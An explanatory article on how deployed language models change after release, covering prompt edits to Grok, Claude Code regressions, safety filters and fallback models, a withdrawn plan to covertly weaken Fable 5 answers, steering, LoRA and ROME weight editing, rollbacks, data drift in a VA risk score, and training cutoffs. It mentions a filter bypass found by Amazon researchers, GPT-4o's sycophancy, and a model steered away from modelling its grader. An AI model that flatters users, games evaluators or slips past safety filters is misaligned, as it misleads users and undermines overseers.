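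A short edit to a chatbot's instructions reaches every user at once, even if the edit is bad. Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to users on the social network X. xAI blamed changed instructions for three incidents there in 2025. In February, Grok briefly censored sources that said Musk and President Trump spread misinformation. xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin attributed this to an employee who had changed the prompt without approval, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

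On 14 May, Grok started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* gives the example of a user who had asked about a baseball player's salary. The replies stopped within a few hours. In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, xAI said that someone had changed the prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 that morning, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reported that the change had bypassed the company's review process. xAI reversed the change and promised further checks, a 24-hour monitoring team, and public copies of its prompts on GitHub.

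Outsiders could therefore read the next change to Grok's instructions. Over the weekend of 4 July, xAI told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). It also told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*). Grok then posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler.

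xAI gave another cause. In the statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the company said that an update to upstream code at about 11 p.m. on 7 July had unexpectedly added a set of discarded instructions. One of them, quoted in Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*, told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". xAI also said that the update had made Grok draw directly on existing X posts, some of them extremist. The code ran for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot and removed it. Both sets of instructions pushed in the same direction, and the public evidence does not separate their effects. If xAI's account is right, a reader of the published prompt would still have missed part of what the model was reading.

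### Settings, retrieved documents and memory

Providers also choose how long a model reasons before it answers. More reasoning generally improves the answer, but takes more time and uses more tokens. The sampling settings, temperature and top-p, affect how varied the replies are. Each of these settings is a single value that a provider can change and restore immediately. None of them can add new facts to the model, and a new default can upset customers who had tuned their software to the old one.

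Retrieval is better suited to correcting facts. Software searches a collection of documents for passages related to the question and adds them to the model's context. A shop that changes its refund policy can edit one page, and the next customer can get the new answer. Restoring the old version of the page undoes the change. The answer will still be wrong if the search finds the wrong passage or the model ignores the right one. Documents from outside sources may also contain falsehoods or planted commands.

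Memory can change a deployed model's behaviour by giving it stored text from earlier conversations or its own notes. How much this helps depends on the model. When Anthropic had its models play the card game Slay the Spire, a folder of saved notes improved Fable 5's performance three times as much as Opus 4.8's. Memory can also make a fault worse. OpenAI saw cases in which ChatGPT flattered users more because of what it remembered about them, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect. Deleting the notes removes their influence on later conversations.

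The software must also decide how much of the current conversation to send with each request. If it leaves something out, the model has no other record of it.

### Three changes to Claude Code

Claude Code uses software, often called a harness, to assemble each request to the model, run the commands the model issues, and return the results. In early March 2026, Anthropic began investigating complaints that Claude Code had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published that April, traced the complaints to three changes. The changes also affected the Claude Agent SDK, a kit for building agents, and Claude Cowork, an office assistant. They did not affect the API, so developers who called the same models directly did not have these faults.

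| Change | Shipped | Reversed or fixed | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Earlier reasoning repeatedly dropped | 26 March | 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Length limit in the system prompt | 16 April | 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort setting from high to medium because Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In Anthropic's own tests, the model at medium effort was slightly less capable and much faster on most tasks. Anthropic announced the change inside Claude Code. Users soon said that Claude Code felt less intelligent, so Anthropic made the setting easier to see and change, but most people stayed on the default. After more complaints, Anthropic restored the default to high, and it set the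 default for the newer Opus 4.7 one step above high.

The second change was meant to save money and time when someone returned to an old session. Claude's written reasoning normally stays in the conversation so that Claude can later see why it made an edit. The servers also cache the conversation, but they discard the cache after the session has been inactive for a while and must then reprocess all of it. Anthropic decided that if a session had been idle for more than an hour, the software would remove its old reasoning once. Because of a bug, the software also removed reasoning on every later turn, keeping only the latest block. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, even the reasoning from the current task disappeared.

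Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its approach. Users saw it forget things, repeat itself and make odd tool choices. The missing text also stopped later requests from matching the cache, which Anthropic believes is why some people used up their allowances unusually fast.

The third change was an instruction to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final reply, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic added it because Opus 4.7 was wordy, and found no decline in several weeks of internal testing. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt to measure each line's effect on a wider set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and they withdrew the instruction immediately.

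The faults overlapped and affected different groups of users, so the complaints looked like a vague general decline. At first, neither Anthropic's evaluations nor its staff's everyday use reproduced the faults. The reasoning bug had passed human and automated code review and several kinds of automated test. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated internal experiments made it harder to see. Once engineers began looking, they needed more than a week to confirm the cause.

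Anthropic calls the idle session a corner case. Simon Willison had eleven such sessions open when the postmortem appeared, and in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (Willison, 2026) he estimated that he spent more time in old sessions than in new ones. A test suite of short, fresh tasks would miss much of what a user like him does.

Anthropic has since committed to having more staff use the exact public version of Claude Code. It will run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt, and continue testing the effect of individual lines. Changes that might make the model less capable will get a longer trial period and a gradual release. The company is also giving its automated code reviewer more of the surrounding code. Given that context and the original change, Opus 4.7 found the reasoning bug, but Opus 4.6 did not.

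InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* collected other objections from users. One suspected that Anthropic had cleared old reasoning to cut its own costs. Another called it deceptive to publish benchmark results obtained with one prompt and then change the prompt without notice. Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files and found that Claude had shifted from reading code before acting to editing it sooner. The symptoms she reported fit Anthropic's explanation, though the postmortem does not confirm all her claims. A user who runs Claude Code unattended may not notice a decline until several tasks later.

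### Filters and fallback models

A filter can stop a harmful answer without changing how the main model would have answered. Anthropic's filters are classifiers, smaller AI systems that examine requests and replies for particular kinds of content. They have their own weights, so a provider can retrain them while the main model stays frozen.

Amazon researchers found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its filters, and in one case to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the repair, which took roughly two weeks. A new classifier blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Some false alarms are deliberate, since Anthropic sets the filters to block requests that are probably harmless in order to miss fewer dangerous ones.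 (How well such filters withstand determined misuse is a separate matter.)

A provider can send a blocked request to a less capable model instead of only refusing it. At launch, Fable 5's filters covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competitor's model. When a filter was triggered, Opus 4.8 answered and the user saw a notice. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. A restricted version, Claude Mythos 5, has the same weights with some of the filters removed. Fable 5 therefore scored about the same as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests, while Mythos 5 scored far higher.

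The fallback model can change without a new version of Fable. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, which covers versions up to Fable 5.2, says that Opus 5 now takes over for biology and chemistry, while Opus 4.8 still handles offensive cybersecurity. In Claude's apps, the conversation stays with Opus until the user switches back. If the user has turned off automatic switching, a blocked request pauses the conversation instead. API customers get a refusal with a reason unless they have set up a fallback. The filters also examine search results, files and memory, so text the user didn't type can cause a switch.

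### The dispute over hidden limits in Fable 5

In June 2026, a dispute arose over requests that Anthropic did not at first send to an older model. The original system card for Fable 5 said Anthropic would limit the model's effectiveness on work such as building the infrastructure to train large language models (quoted in Willison, 2026, *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*). Fable would still answer, but Anthropic would weaken the answer by modifying the prompt, steering the model's internal activity or using a small set of additional weights. Anthropic would not tell users it was doing this. It expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

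Anthropic said it worried that Fable would speed up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. Its terms already banned the use of Claude to develop competing models. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's later explanation of why it had hidden the limits. Anthropic said that a visible safeguard takes longer to make robust because people can probe it for weaknesses, while a hidden one could be narrower and ship quickly with very few false alarms.

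Researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, wrote in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that he could not trust the model for his own work, and asked why Anthropic had not used a visible filter as it did for biology. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Goldman also reported that Behnam Neyshabur, formerly of Anthropic, feared for AI research on cancer and Alzheimer's disease. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that others worried about academic research.

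On 10 June, a day after the launch, Anthropic said it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. It would now visibly send flagged requests to Opus 4.8, and the API would return a reason for a refusal. Lambert welcomed the change but said it did not fully restore trust. Willison wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals.

The apology also did not address an objection from Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai. He argued that Anthropic was using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, and that this would advance the frontier and concentrate power. According to Fortune (2026), he proposed that the leading company agree not to use its top model for such work, while everyone else could. His proposal would not address Anthropic's worry that less careful developers would catch up.

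The critics' strongest objection was to the secrecy. A researcher who got a poor answer could not have told whether the model had made a mistake, the servers had a fault or Anthropic had weakened the reply on purpose. Ordinary benchmarks would have been unlikely to reveal deliberate weakening at a rate of three requests in 10,000. Less than seven weeks earlier, Anthropic had written in its Claude Code postmortem that it never intentionally degrades its models.

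### Steering the model's internal activity

Steering, one of the methods in the withdrawn policy, changes the numbers that pass between a model's layers. Suppose engineers want a model to be more formal. They run it on formal and informal examples, record the numbers at one layer, and subtract the average for the informal examples from the average for the formal ones. The result is a list of numbers, v. During use, the software adds a multiple of it to the layer's output h:

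h′ = h + αv

A positive α makes the model more formal, and a negative one makes it less formal. The weights stay the same, and setting α to zero switches the effect off. A provider can apply the effect to only some requests.

Steering suits broad tendencies such as tone better than individual facts, and it often changes more than the engineers intend. Later layers receive combinations of numbers that may have occurred rarely or never in training. In 2024, Anthropic briefly let the public use a version of Claude with a strengthened internal feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model mentioned the bridge in answers on almost any subject. When Anthropic steered Mythos 5 away from thinking about how a grader would judge it, the model also communicated differently in coding tasks. Tests of the unsteered model do not cover such effects, even though the weights are identical.

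### Add-on weights and edited weights

A provider can go further and train a small set of additional weights while leaving the original ones alone. The best-known method is LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA*. It replaces a matrix W with

W′ = W + BA,

where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With B 8 columns wide and A 8 rows deep, the two contain 65,536 between them, or 0.4% as many. Engineers train only A and B, on examples of the behaviour they want. The resulting file is small enough to swap in and out, and removing it restores the original model.

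The model with the add-on is still a new artifact, like the updated models of Liu and colleagues, and a few new weights can affect its behaviour well beyond the examples used to train them. Anthropic's original plan for Fable 5 listed this kind of training as one possible method. If Anthropic had used it, some requests to the model ID claude-fable-5 would have been handled with different effective weights from the rest, even though the stored snapshot had not changed.

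Editing methods change a few of the original weights directly, usually to replace a fact. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced an influential one called ROME. Suppose an engineer wants a model to answer that the Space Needle is in Paris instead of Seattle. ROME treats one matrix W in a middle layer as a store of associations. A list of numbers representing the subject, called a key, goes in, and a list representing information about it, called a value, comes out. The edit has four steps:

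1. Find a layer that matters for recalling facts. The researchers disrupted the model's representation of the subject, then restored one internal state at a time to see which brought back the right answer.
2. Run the model on several texts that mention the Space Needle and average the numbers entering W at the last token of the name. This is the key, k\*.
3. Search for an output v\* that makes the model answer "Paris" while changing its general description of the Space Needle as little as possible.
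4. Change W so that k\* produces v\*, with the least disturbance to other keys.

The last step has an exact solution:

W′ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

C is a matrix that summarises which keys commonly occur in ordinary text. Multiplying W′ by k\* gives v\*, as intended. For any other key k, the output shifts by the same correction, v\* − Wk\*, multiplied by

r = (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*).

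A key with r = 0 is unaffected, but one with r = 0.1 receives a tenth of the correction, even though the edit wasn't meant to change its fact. One such edit may do little harm, but the disturbances accumulate. Suppose 1,000 unrelated edits each disturb a fact by 3% of a typical correction, in random directions. The total disturbance is about √1000 × 0.03 = 0.95 of a typical correction, almost as much as an edit aimed at that fact.

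MEMIT, a later method from the same group, spreads changes over several layers and can insert thousands of facts in one batch. Repeated edits still cause problems, however. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, applied ROME and MEMIT repeatedly to a model. The model at first slowly lost earlier edits and some of its general ability, then lost both abruptly.

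Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, found that even single edits worked less well than earlier research had suggested. Many earlier tests gave the model the correct answer up to each token and checked whether it could predict the next one. When the model had to write the whole answer itself, success fell from about 96% to 38.5%. The editing methods failed badly when 1,000 edits were made in sequence.

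An edit can also leave the model inconsistent. A model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris may still describe it as near Seattle's other landmarks. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) found that editing methods often failed to update facts that followed from the edited one. For a fact that changes often, a retrieved document is usually safer, because the model can read the surrounding details and engineers can replace the document.

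A provider can calculate one edit in seconds or minutes and reverse the edit by reloading the original file. Testing the edited model takes much longer. As with Kaya's quantized models, small changes to the weights can change which requests a model refuses, so the size of an edit is a poor guide to which tests a provider may skip. Laws and standards may also treat a modified model differently from the original.

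### Replacing and retiring a snapshot

If none of these repairs is enough, the provider can replace the whole snapshot with a newly trained one or an earlier one that worked. OpenAI did both within a few days in April 2025. It had released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024, all under the same product name, and each changed the model's weights through further training.

OpenAI released another update over 24 and 25 April. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a preliminary explanation. The company had combined several changes that each looked useful, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together, these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

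The model had done well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and the company released the model. By Sunday 27 April, it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday they began restoring the previous version of the weights, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable.

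OpenAI now treats problems such as deception and poor personality as possible reasons to stop a launch, even when the measurements look good. It also added tests for sycophancy and promised to announce small updates. It had not actively announced this update because it expected the change to be subtle.

A rollback is possible only while the provider keeps the old snapshot and has servers to run it on. Providers eventually retire snapshots, and people who built on them must then move to another model. Even Anthropic spends weeks adjusting Claude Code before a new Claude release, because each model behaves slightly differently. Such adjustments can go wrong, as Claude Code's length limit did. A business whose model is retired must make similar adjustments to its own prompts, filters and tests, on the provider's schedule.

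Researchers can lose the means to repeat an experiment when a company shuts down a model. In March 2023, OpenAI gave users only a few days' notice that it would shut down Codex, an early programming model unrelated to its current tool of that name. Kapoor and Narayanan pointed out in *OpenAI's policies hinder reproducible research on language models* (2023) that many academic papers depended on the model. OpenAI then agreed to keep it available to researchers.

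Some people also become attached to a model's manner. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, and the company soon restored GPT-4o for paying customers, then removed it again in February 2026.

Access can end without notice. On 12 June 2026, three days after the launch of Fable 5, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with the new cybersecurity filter, so customers who had tested their software in June got the same weights but a different served system. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can avoid such an interruption by running the same file on their own machines, but must then also maintain the serving software and filters.

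## How a fixed model loses accuracy as the world changes

Someone who runs a downloaded model can keep its weights, software and settings identical for years, and the model may still get worse at its job because the job changes. A frozen model on fixed software is a function f that turns an input x into an output f(x). (For a language model, f(x) can stand for its most likely answer.) Its average error at time t is

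error(t) = Σ Pₜ(x, y) · L(f(x), y)

The sum runs over every possible input x and correct answer y. Pₜ(x, y) is the share of cases at time t with that input and answer, and L is the penalty for answering f(x) when the truth is y. Only Pₜ depends on time, so if the average error changes, the mix of cases must have changed.

### Three kinds of drift

Statisticians split this mix into two factors:

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X)

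P(X) is how often each input occurs, and P(Y|X) is how likely each outcome is for a given input. Together they determine P(Y), the overall rate of each outcome. Drift is a change in any of these over time.

**Input shift** is a change in P(X). Suppose a company trains an app to identify trees from summer photographs, and in November its users send pictures of bare twigs. The correct label for a picture of an oak twig is still "oak", so P(Y|X) is the same, but the app's training data included few pictures of bare twigs.

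**Outcome-rate shift** is a change in P(Y). More of the people who visit a doctor have flu in January than in July, although flu causes the same symptoms in both months.

**A changed relation**, often called concept drift, is a change in P(Y|X). A three-bedroom house may sell for far more than an identical one did five years ago, so a model trained on the old prices will undervalue it.

The categories overlap. By Bayes' rule, P(Y|X) = P(X|Y) · P(Y) / P(X), so when flu becomes more common, a patient with a given cough is also more likely to have it. But P(X|Y), the pattern of symptoms among people with flu, stays the same, so an engineer who knows the new flu rate can correct the model's probabilities with a formula. There is no such formula for house prices that have risen unevenly, so the engineer needs new sales data.

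Drift doesn't always reduce accuracy. If the tree app recognises twigs as reliably as leaves, a rise in twig photos won't lower its accuracy. Accuracy can also fall without drift, as it did when faults in Anthropic's serving software degraded Claude's replies in 2025.

### A risk score for five million veterans

The US Veterans Health Administration (VA) uses a model called Care Assessment Needs (CAN) to estimate how likely each patient is to die or be hospitalized within 90 days. Version 2.5, which the VA trained on records from 2016 and deployed in January 2019, is a logistic regression. It multiplies facts about the patient by fixed coefficients, adds the results and converts the total into a probability. The software then ranks all patients from 0 to 99, and several VA offices treat a score of 90 or more as high risk.

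In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (2025), Kolla, Linn and colleagues applied the original coefficients to patients' records from each December between 2016 and 2020, then checked who had died or entered hospital by the following March. The data contain 27.8 million observations of 7.2 million veterans.

Precision, the share of flagged patients who went on to have the outcome, fell from 18.3% to 14.3%. The false-alarm rate, the share of patients without the outcome whom the model flagged, rose from 8.5% to 8.8%. Among the 5.3 million veterans without the outcome in the final year, that rise meant 18,288 more false positives than the roughly 450,000 expected at the old rate. The hit rate, the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flagged, did not change notably over the period.

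The problem did not show up in overall accuracy. According to the study's yearly table, the model classified 89.87% of patients correctly in both the first year and the last. Accuracy is a poor measure for a rare outcome, since a model that flagged nobody would have been right about 96% of the time or more.

The loss of precision also affected a statistic that VA offices use to judge care, the share of high-risk veterans who receive a palliative care visit. Among the high-risk veterans who received a visit, the share of false positives rose from 61.2% for 2018 to 69.1% for 2020. An administrator would not have seen this change in the mix of patients from the statistic itself, which only moved from 2.9% to 2.8%.

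Kolla and colleagues found no significant drift in performance between 2016 and 2018, and they link the later decline to the COVID-19 pandemic. The timing only partly fits that explanation. Judging by the yearly rates, precision fell most between the scores of December 2018 (18.4%) and December 2019 (15.7%). The 90 days after December 2019 ended in March 2020, just as the pandemic was taking hold in the United States, so something else probably contributed.

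Nineteen of the model's inputs shifted markedly over the whole period, including hospital admissions, office visits, telephone consultations and several laboratory results. To test whether these inputs were responsible for the drift, the researchers retrained the model on the 2016 records without them, but performance drifted just as much. They also retrained the full model on records from 2018 and 2019, but the article's main text gives no figures for those versions, so it does not show how much newer data would have helped.

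### Why the precision fell

Precision depends on the outcome rate as well as on the model. If π is the outcome rate,

precision = (hit rate × π) / (hit rate × π + false-alarm rate × (1 − π))

The following calculation uses the study's published rates but does not appear in the study. In the first year, the hit rate was 48.4%, the false-alarm rate 8.49% and the outcome rate 3.76%. The middle column of the table keeps the first-year hit and false-alarm rates but lowers the outcome rate to 2.97%, its value in the final year.

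| Per 100,000 veterans | December 2016 | Only the outcome rate changes | December 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the outcome | 3,760 | 2,970 | 2,970 |
| Correctly flagged | 1,820 | 1,438 | 1,420 |
| Wrongly flagged | 8,170 | 8,238 | 8,570 |
| Precision | 18.2% | 14.9% | 14.2% |

(The study's own estimates of precision, 18.3% and 14.3%, differ slightly from those its yearly rates imply.)

The lower outcome rate alone reduces precision to about 14.9%, which is most of the fall. Part of the rest arises because the VA always uses the CAN score to flag the top tenth of patients, however many are in danger. The middle column contains only 9,676 flagged veterans, so the software would have to flag another 314 with lower scores. If none of those had the outcome, precision would be 14.4%.

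So most of the decline in precision could have happened without any change in the model's ability to rank patients. Consistent with this, the model's area under the curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome has a higher score than one without it, remained stable. Even if every veteran who had the outcome had been in the top tenth, precision would have fallen from 37.6% in the first year to 29.7% in the last.

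The calculation doesn't show why the outcome rate fell. Kolla and colleagues mention fewer hospital admissions during quarantine as one possible reason. A veteran who was seriously ill but stayed at home would then count as a false positive, although the model had been right about the illness.

The choice of remedy depends on the cause. For small, frequent shifts, Kolla and colleagues recommend recalibration, which adjusts a model's probabilities without changing its coefficients. They suggest retraining for large, lasting changes, such as the growth of remote appointments. The usual recalibration methods keep patients in the same order, so the same people would remain in CAN's top tenth. Flagging everyone above a fixed probability would let the list shrink as the outcome became rarer, provided the probabilities were accurate, but the VA's model had become miscalibrated among the patients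 it rated most at risk.

The same arithmetic can make a medical model perform worse than expected on its first day of use. Developers often test models on collections with an unusually high share of diseased samples. In *High Time for Pathology AI*, Yousef, Attia and colleagues (2026) warn that predictive values from such collections may not apply to routine practice.

### What the "91%" figure measured

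*Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022) paired 32 datasets with four standard methods: a linear model, two methods based on decision trees, and a small neural network. It found degradation over time in 91% of the 128 pairs, a much-repeated statistic that suggests nearly all models decay.

For each pair, they simulated 20,000 deployments. In each simulation, they trained the model on the year of data before a random date and tested it some number of days after that date. They then divided the later error by the error at the time of training, so a ratio of 2 means that the mean squared error has doubled. They used only pairs that predicted well at the start, and datasets without abrupt changes in the quantity being predicted.

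Towards Data Science's *91% of ML Models Degrade in Time* applied the result to machine learning in general, which the sample can't support. The 32 datasets cover flight delays at 15 airports, the prices of 11 shares, delays at four outpatient clinics, and the temperature and humidity in Basel. Every model predicted a number from a year of dated records, and none was a language model or an image classifier. Datasets from the same industry are also likely to rise and fall together, so the 128 pairs provide much less evidence than 128 independent models would. The paper also gives no threshold for how much the error had to grow for a pair to count as degraded.

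On the same weather data, the neural network predicted well for about a year and then deteriorated sharply, while the linear model remained accurate. Some errors rose and fell over a 365-day cycle, so a model could improve again as it aged. A network trained on three months of weather had higher peak errors than one trained on a full year. In other cases, the median error stayed low while the gap between good and bad predictions widened. An operator who watched only the average would miss this change.

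A frozen model's expected error changes only if the mix of cases does. Vela and colleagues therefore can't be literally right in concluding that "AI aging" is a separate phenomenon that drift in the data can't fully explain. But the relevant change may be too subtle to see in a plot of the data, and one model may depend on a pattern that another ignores, so visible drift is a poor guide to whether a particular model has lost accuracy.

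### Training cutoffs

Users of language models notice drift most when the relation between questions and answers changes, so that the same question has a different right answer. A model's training cutoff is the date its training data ends. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving AI-written code, found stated cutoffs ranging from June 2024 for GPT-4.1 to June 2026 for Anthropic's current models. It found no stated cutoffs for models from DeepSeek, Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot.

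A single cutoff date can mislead, because developers train models in stages. The main training data for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra ends in September 2025, but the data for later training stages runs to May 2026. For Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic gives February 2025 as the limit of reliable knowledge and July 2025 as the end of the training data.

*Dated Data* (2024) introduced the term "effective cutoff" for the date at which a model's knowledge of a particular resource actually ends. In its example, someone asks a model with an advertised cutoff of 2023 for tax advice, unaware that its knowledge of the tax code ends in 2022. The paper traces such gaps to the training data, because recent copies of the web contain much old material and the software that removes duplicates often misses older versions of the same page.

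Researchers measure effective cutoffs by asking a model about dated events and finding where its scores drop. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) used 1,713 questions drawn from the news. Two other papers used financial facts, because a test of market forecasting is invalid if the model has already learned the outcome. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) used 9,000 multiple-choice questions about the Chinese and US economies and markets. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 2,226 US inflation figures, share prices, interest-rate decisions and similar facts.

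| Model | Stated cutoff | Measured cutoff | Source of measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | mid-2021 | Qian and colleagues |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | September 2023 | Pęzik and colleagues |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2023 | Pęzik and colleagues |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | February 2025 | Li and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | February 2026 | June 2026 | Li and colleagues |
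| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | March 2026 | Li and colleagues |
| GPT-6 Astra | April 2026 | June 2026 | Li and colleagues |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | June 2026 | Li and colleagues |

The methods define the cutoff differently. Li and colleagues report the first month in which scores reach their lower level, so a difference of a month or two from the stated date means little. GPT-5.6 Sol seems to have learned some facts from after its stated cutoff, but when the researchers repeated the analysis on resampled questions, 90% of the cutoff estimates fell between March and June 2026.

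The two results for Llama 3.3 show that a model's effective cutoff depends on the subject. The model could answer questions about news from 2023, but it did no better than guessing on US economic figures from after mid-2021. Google similarly says that Gemini 3.8 Flash has an earlier limit of January 2025 for some subjects.

A model may also know gradually less about more recent events. Haiku 5.5's scores started to decline in October 2025, eight months before they reached the lower level, probably because the web did not yet say much about the latest events when Anthropic collected its data. Pęzik and colleagues found an early partial drop in Claude Sonnet 4, in February 2023, and suggest that it may mark the end of one stage of training. But their results also show a drop in the same month for models from Google, Meta, Mistral, Moonshot and others, and it seems unlikely that so many companies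 ended a training stage at once. A simpler explanation is a change in the difficulty of the questions or in what the web contains.

A model's answer about its own cutoff can be wrong. The open model gpt-oss-120b gave September 2021, two years before the measured date. Qian and colleagues had GPT-5 choose between options that paired each value with "I know this value" or "I do not know this value". It chose "know" for 38% of the facts but answered 76% correctly in a separate test, including 61% of those it had marked as unknown. The researchers had excluded numerical questions that could be answered correctly with the previous month's figure. When they told GPT-5 to answer as if on a past date, it almost stopped claiming to know the outcomes, but its accuracy hardly changed.

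A model's accuracy can fall steeply after its effective cutoff. Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol for the quarterly earnings per share of 50 large US companies, and accepted answers within five cents or 10% of the true figure, whichever was larger. The model answered correctly for 87% of the results published before its scores on the main test started to fall, and for 31% of those published after its scores had stopped falling.

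### How far search closes the gap

Search and retrieval let a model answer from current documents. The facts in its weights remain out of date, but the way to get an answer from a document changes much less than the facts do. Two studies from 2026 show a large gain that depends heavily on the software around the model.

Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2026), in *LiveNewsBench*, used 200 questions about news from November and December 2025, most of which required several searches. Without internet access, GPT-5.2 answered 21.5% correctly, partly by shrewd guessing. Asked which US agency had attacked a Venezuelan dock, for instance, it inferred from the CIA's history that the CIA was the likeliest. Here are the results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with two kinds of search:

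| Model | No search | Researchers' search software | Developer's search service |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 21.5% | 74.0% | 90.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.0% | 82.0% | 40.0% |

The developers' services may have allowed more or fewer searches than the researchers' software, so the last two columns are not a controlled comparison. Still, Sonnet 4.5 lost 42 points when only the search system changed. Some models gained little from search because they couldn't operate it. Kimi K2 Thinking, for example, issued badly formed commands in 44% of cases and reached only 48%.

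*Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) examined why errors remain, using 225 facts that had changed after 16 February 2026, such as footballers' clubs, company officers and warnings on drug labels. GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest model in its family, answered 23.3% of direct questions correctly without search and 93.5% with it, excluding questions it declined to answer.

In more than half of its searches, Luna opened no page and relied on the short extracts in the search results. On 8 August 2026, the researchers asked it to check the statement that Alex Chriss was PayPal's chief executive. Enrique Lores had taken over on 1 March, but Luna ran one search, opened none of the 18 results and confirmed the statement, citing an old article on PayPal's own website.

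The researchers then gave Luna and six configurations of open models identical search results. Answers were out of date 6.4% of the time when the model had opened no page, compared with 1.3% when it had opened a page and cited it. Harder questions might account for some of that difference, so the researchers tested the effect directly by putting the relevant Wikipedia page into the prompt. Gemma 4 31B endorsed 14 of 50 outdated claims about athletes' clubs when it had to search, and none when the page was in the prompt. The much smaller Qwen3 8B still endorsed 8 of 49 with the page, down from 16.

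Walters and colleagues examined such failures by estimating which answer Qwen3 8B favoured at each layer. The model favoured the new club in some of the upper layers but switched to the old one before the end, so the current document had influenced the calculation without changing the final answer.

Extracts from search results are also much less useful for some subjects than others. They contained the current fact for 91% of questions about whether a person had died, but only 8% of questions about drug labels. A model that answers a question about a drug from extracts alone will usually miss any new warning on the label.

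A model may also fail to search because nothing in the question suggests that the answer has changed. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B, without search, whether factory workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood needed intervention. The model applied older, less protective US thresholds and didn't mention that the European Union had adopted 15 micrograms as its limit in February 2024.

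### Outdated code

Programming libraries, which are packages of ready-made functions, change constantly. Their maintainers rename functions, alter the inputs they accept, and mark old ones as deprecated, meaning programmers should stop using them. *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies* (2026) cites earlier research in which models recommended deprecated functions despite safer replacements, mainly because their training data was old. According to *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026), that research found deprecated functions in 25–38% of cases across eight Python libraries.

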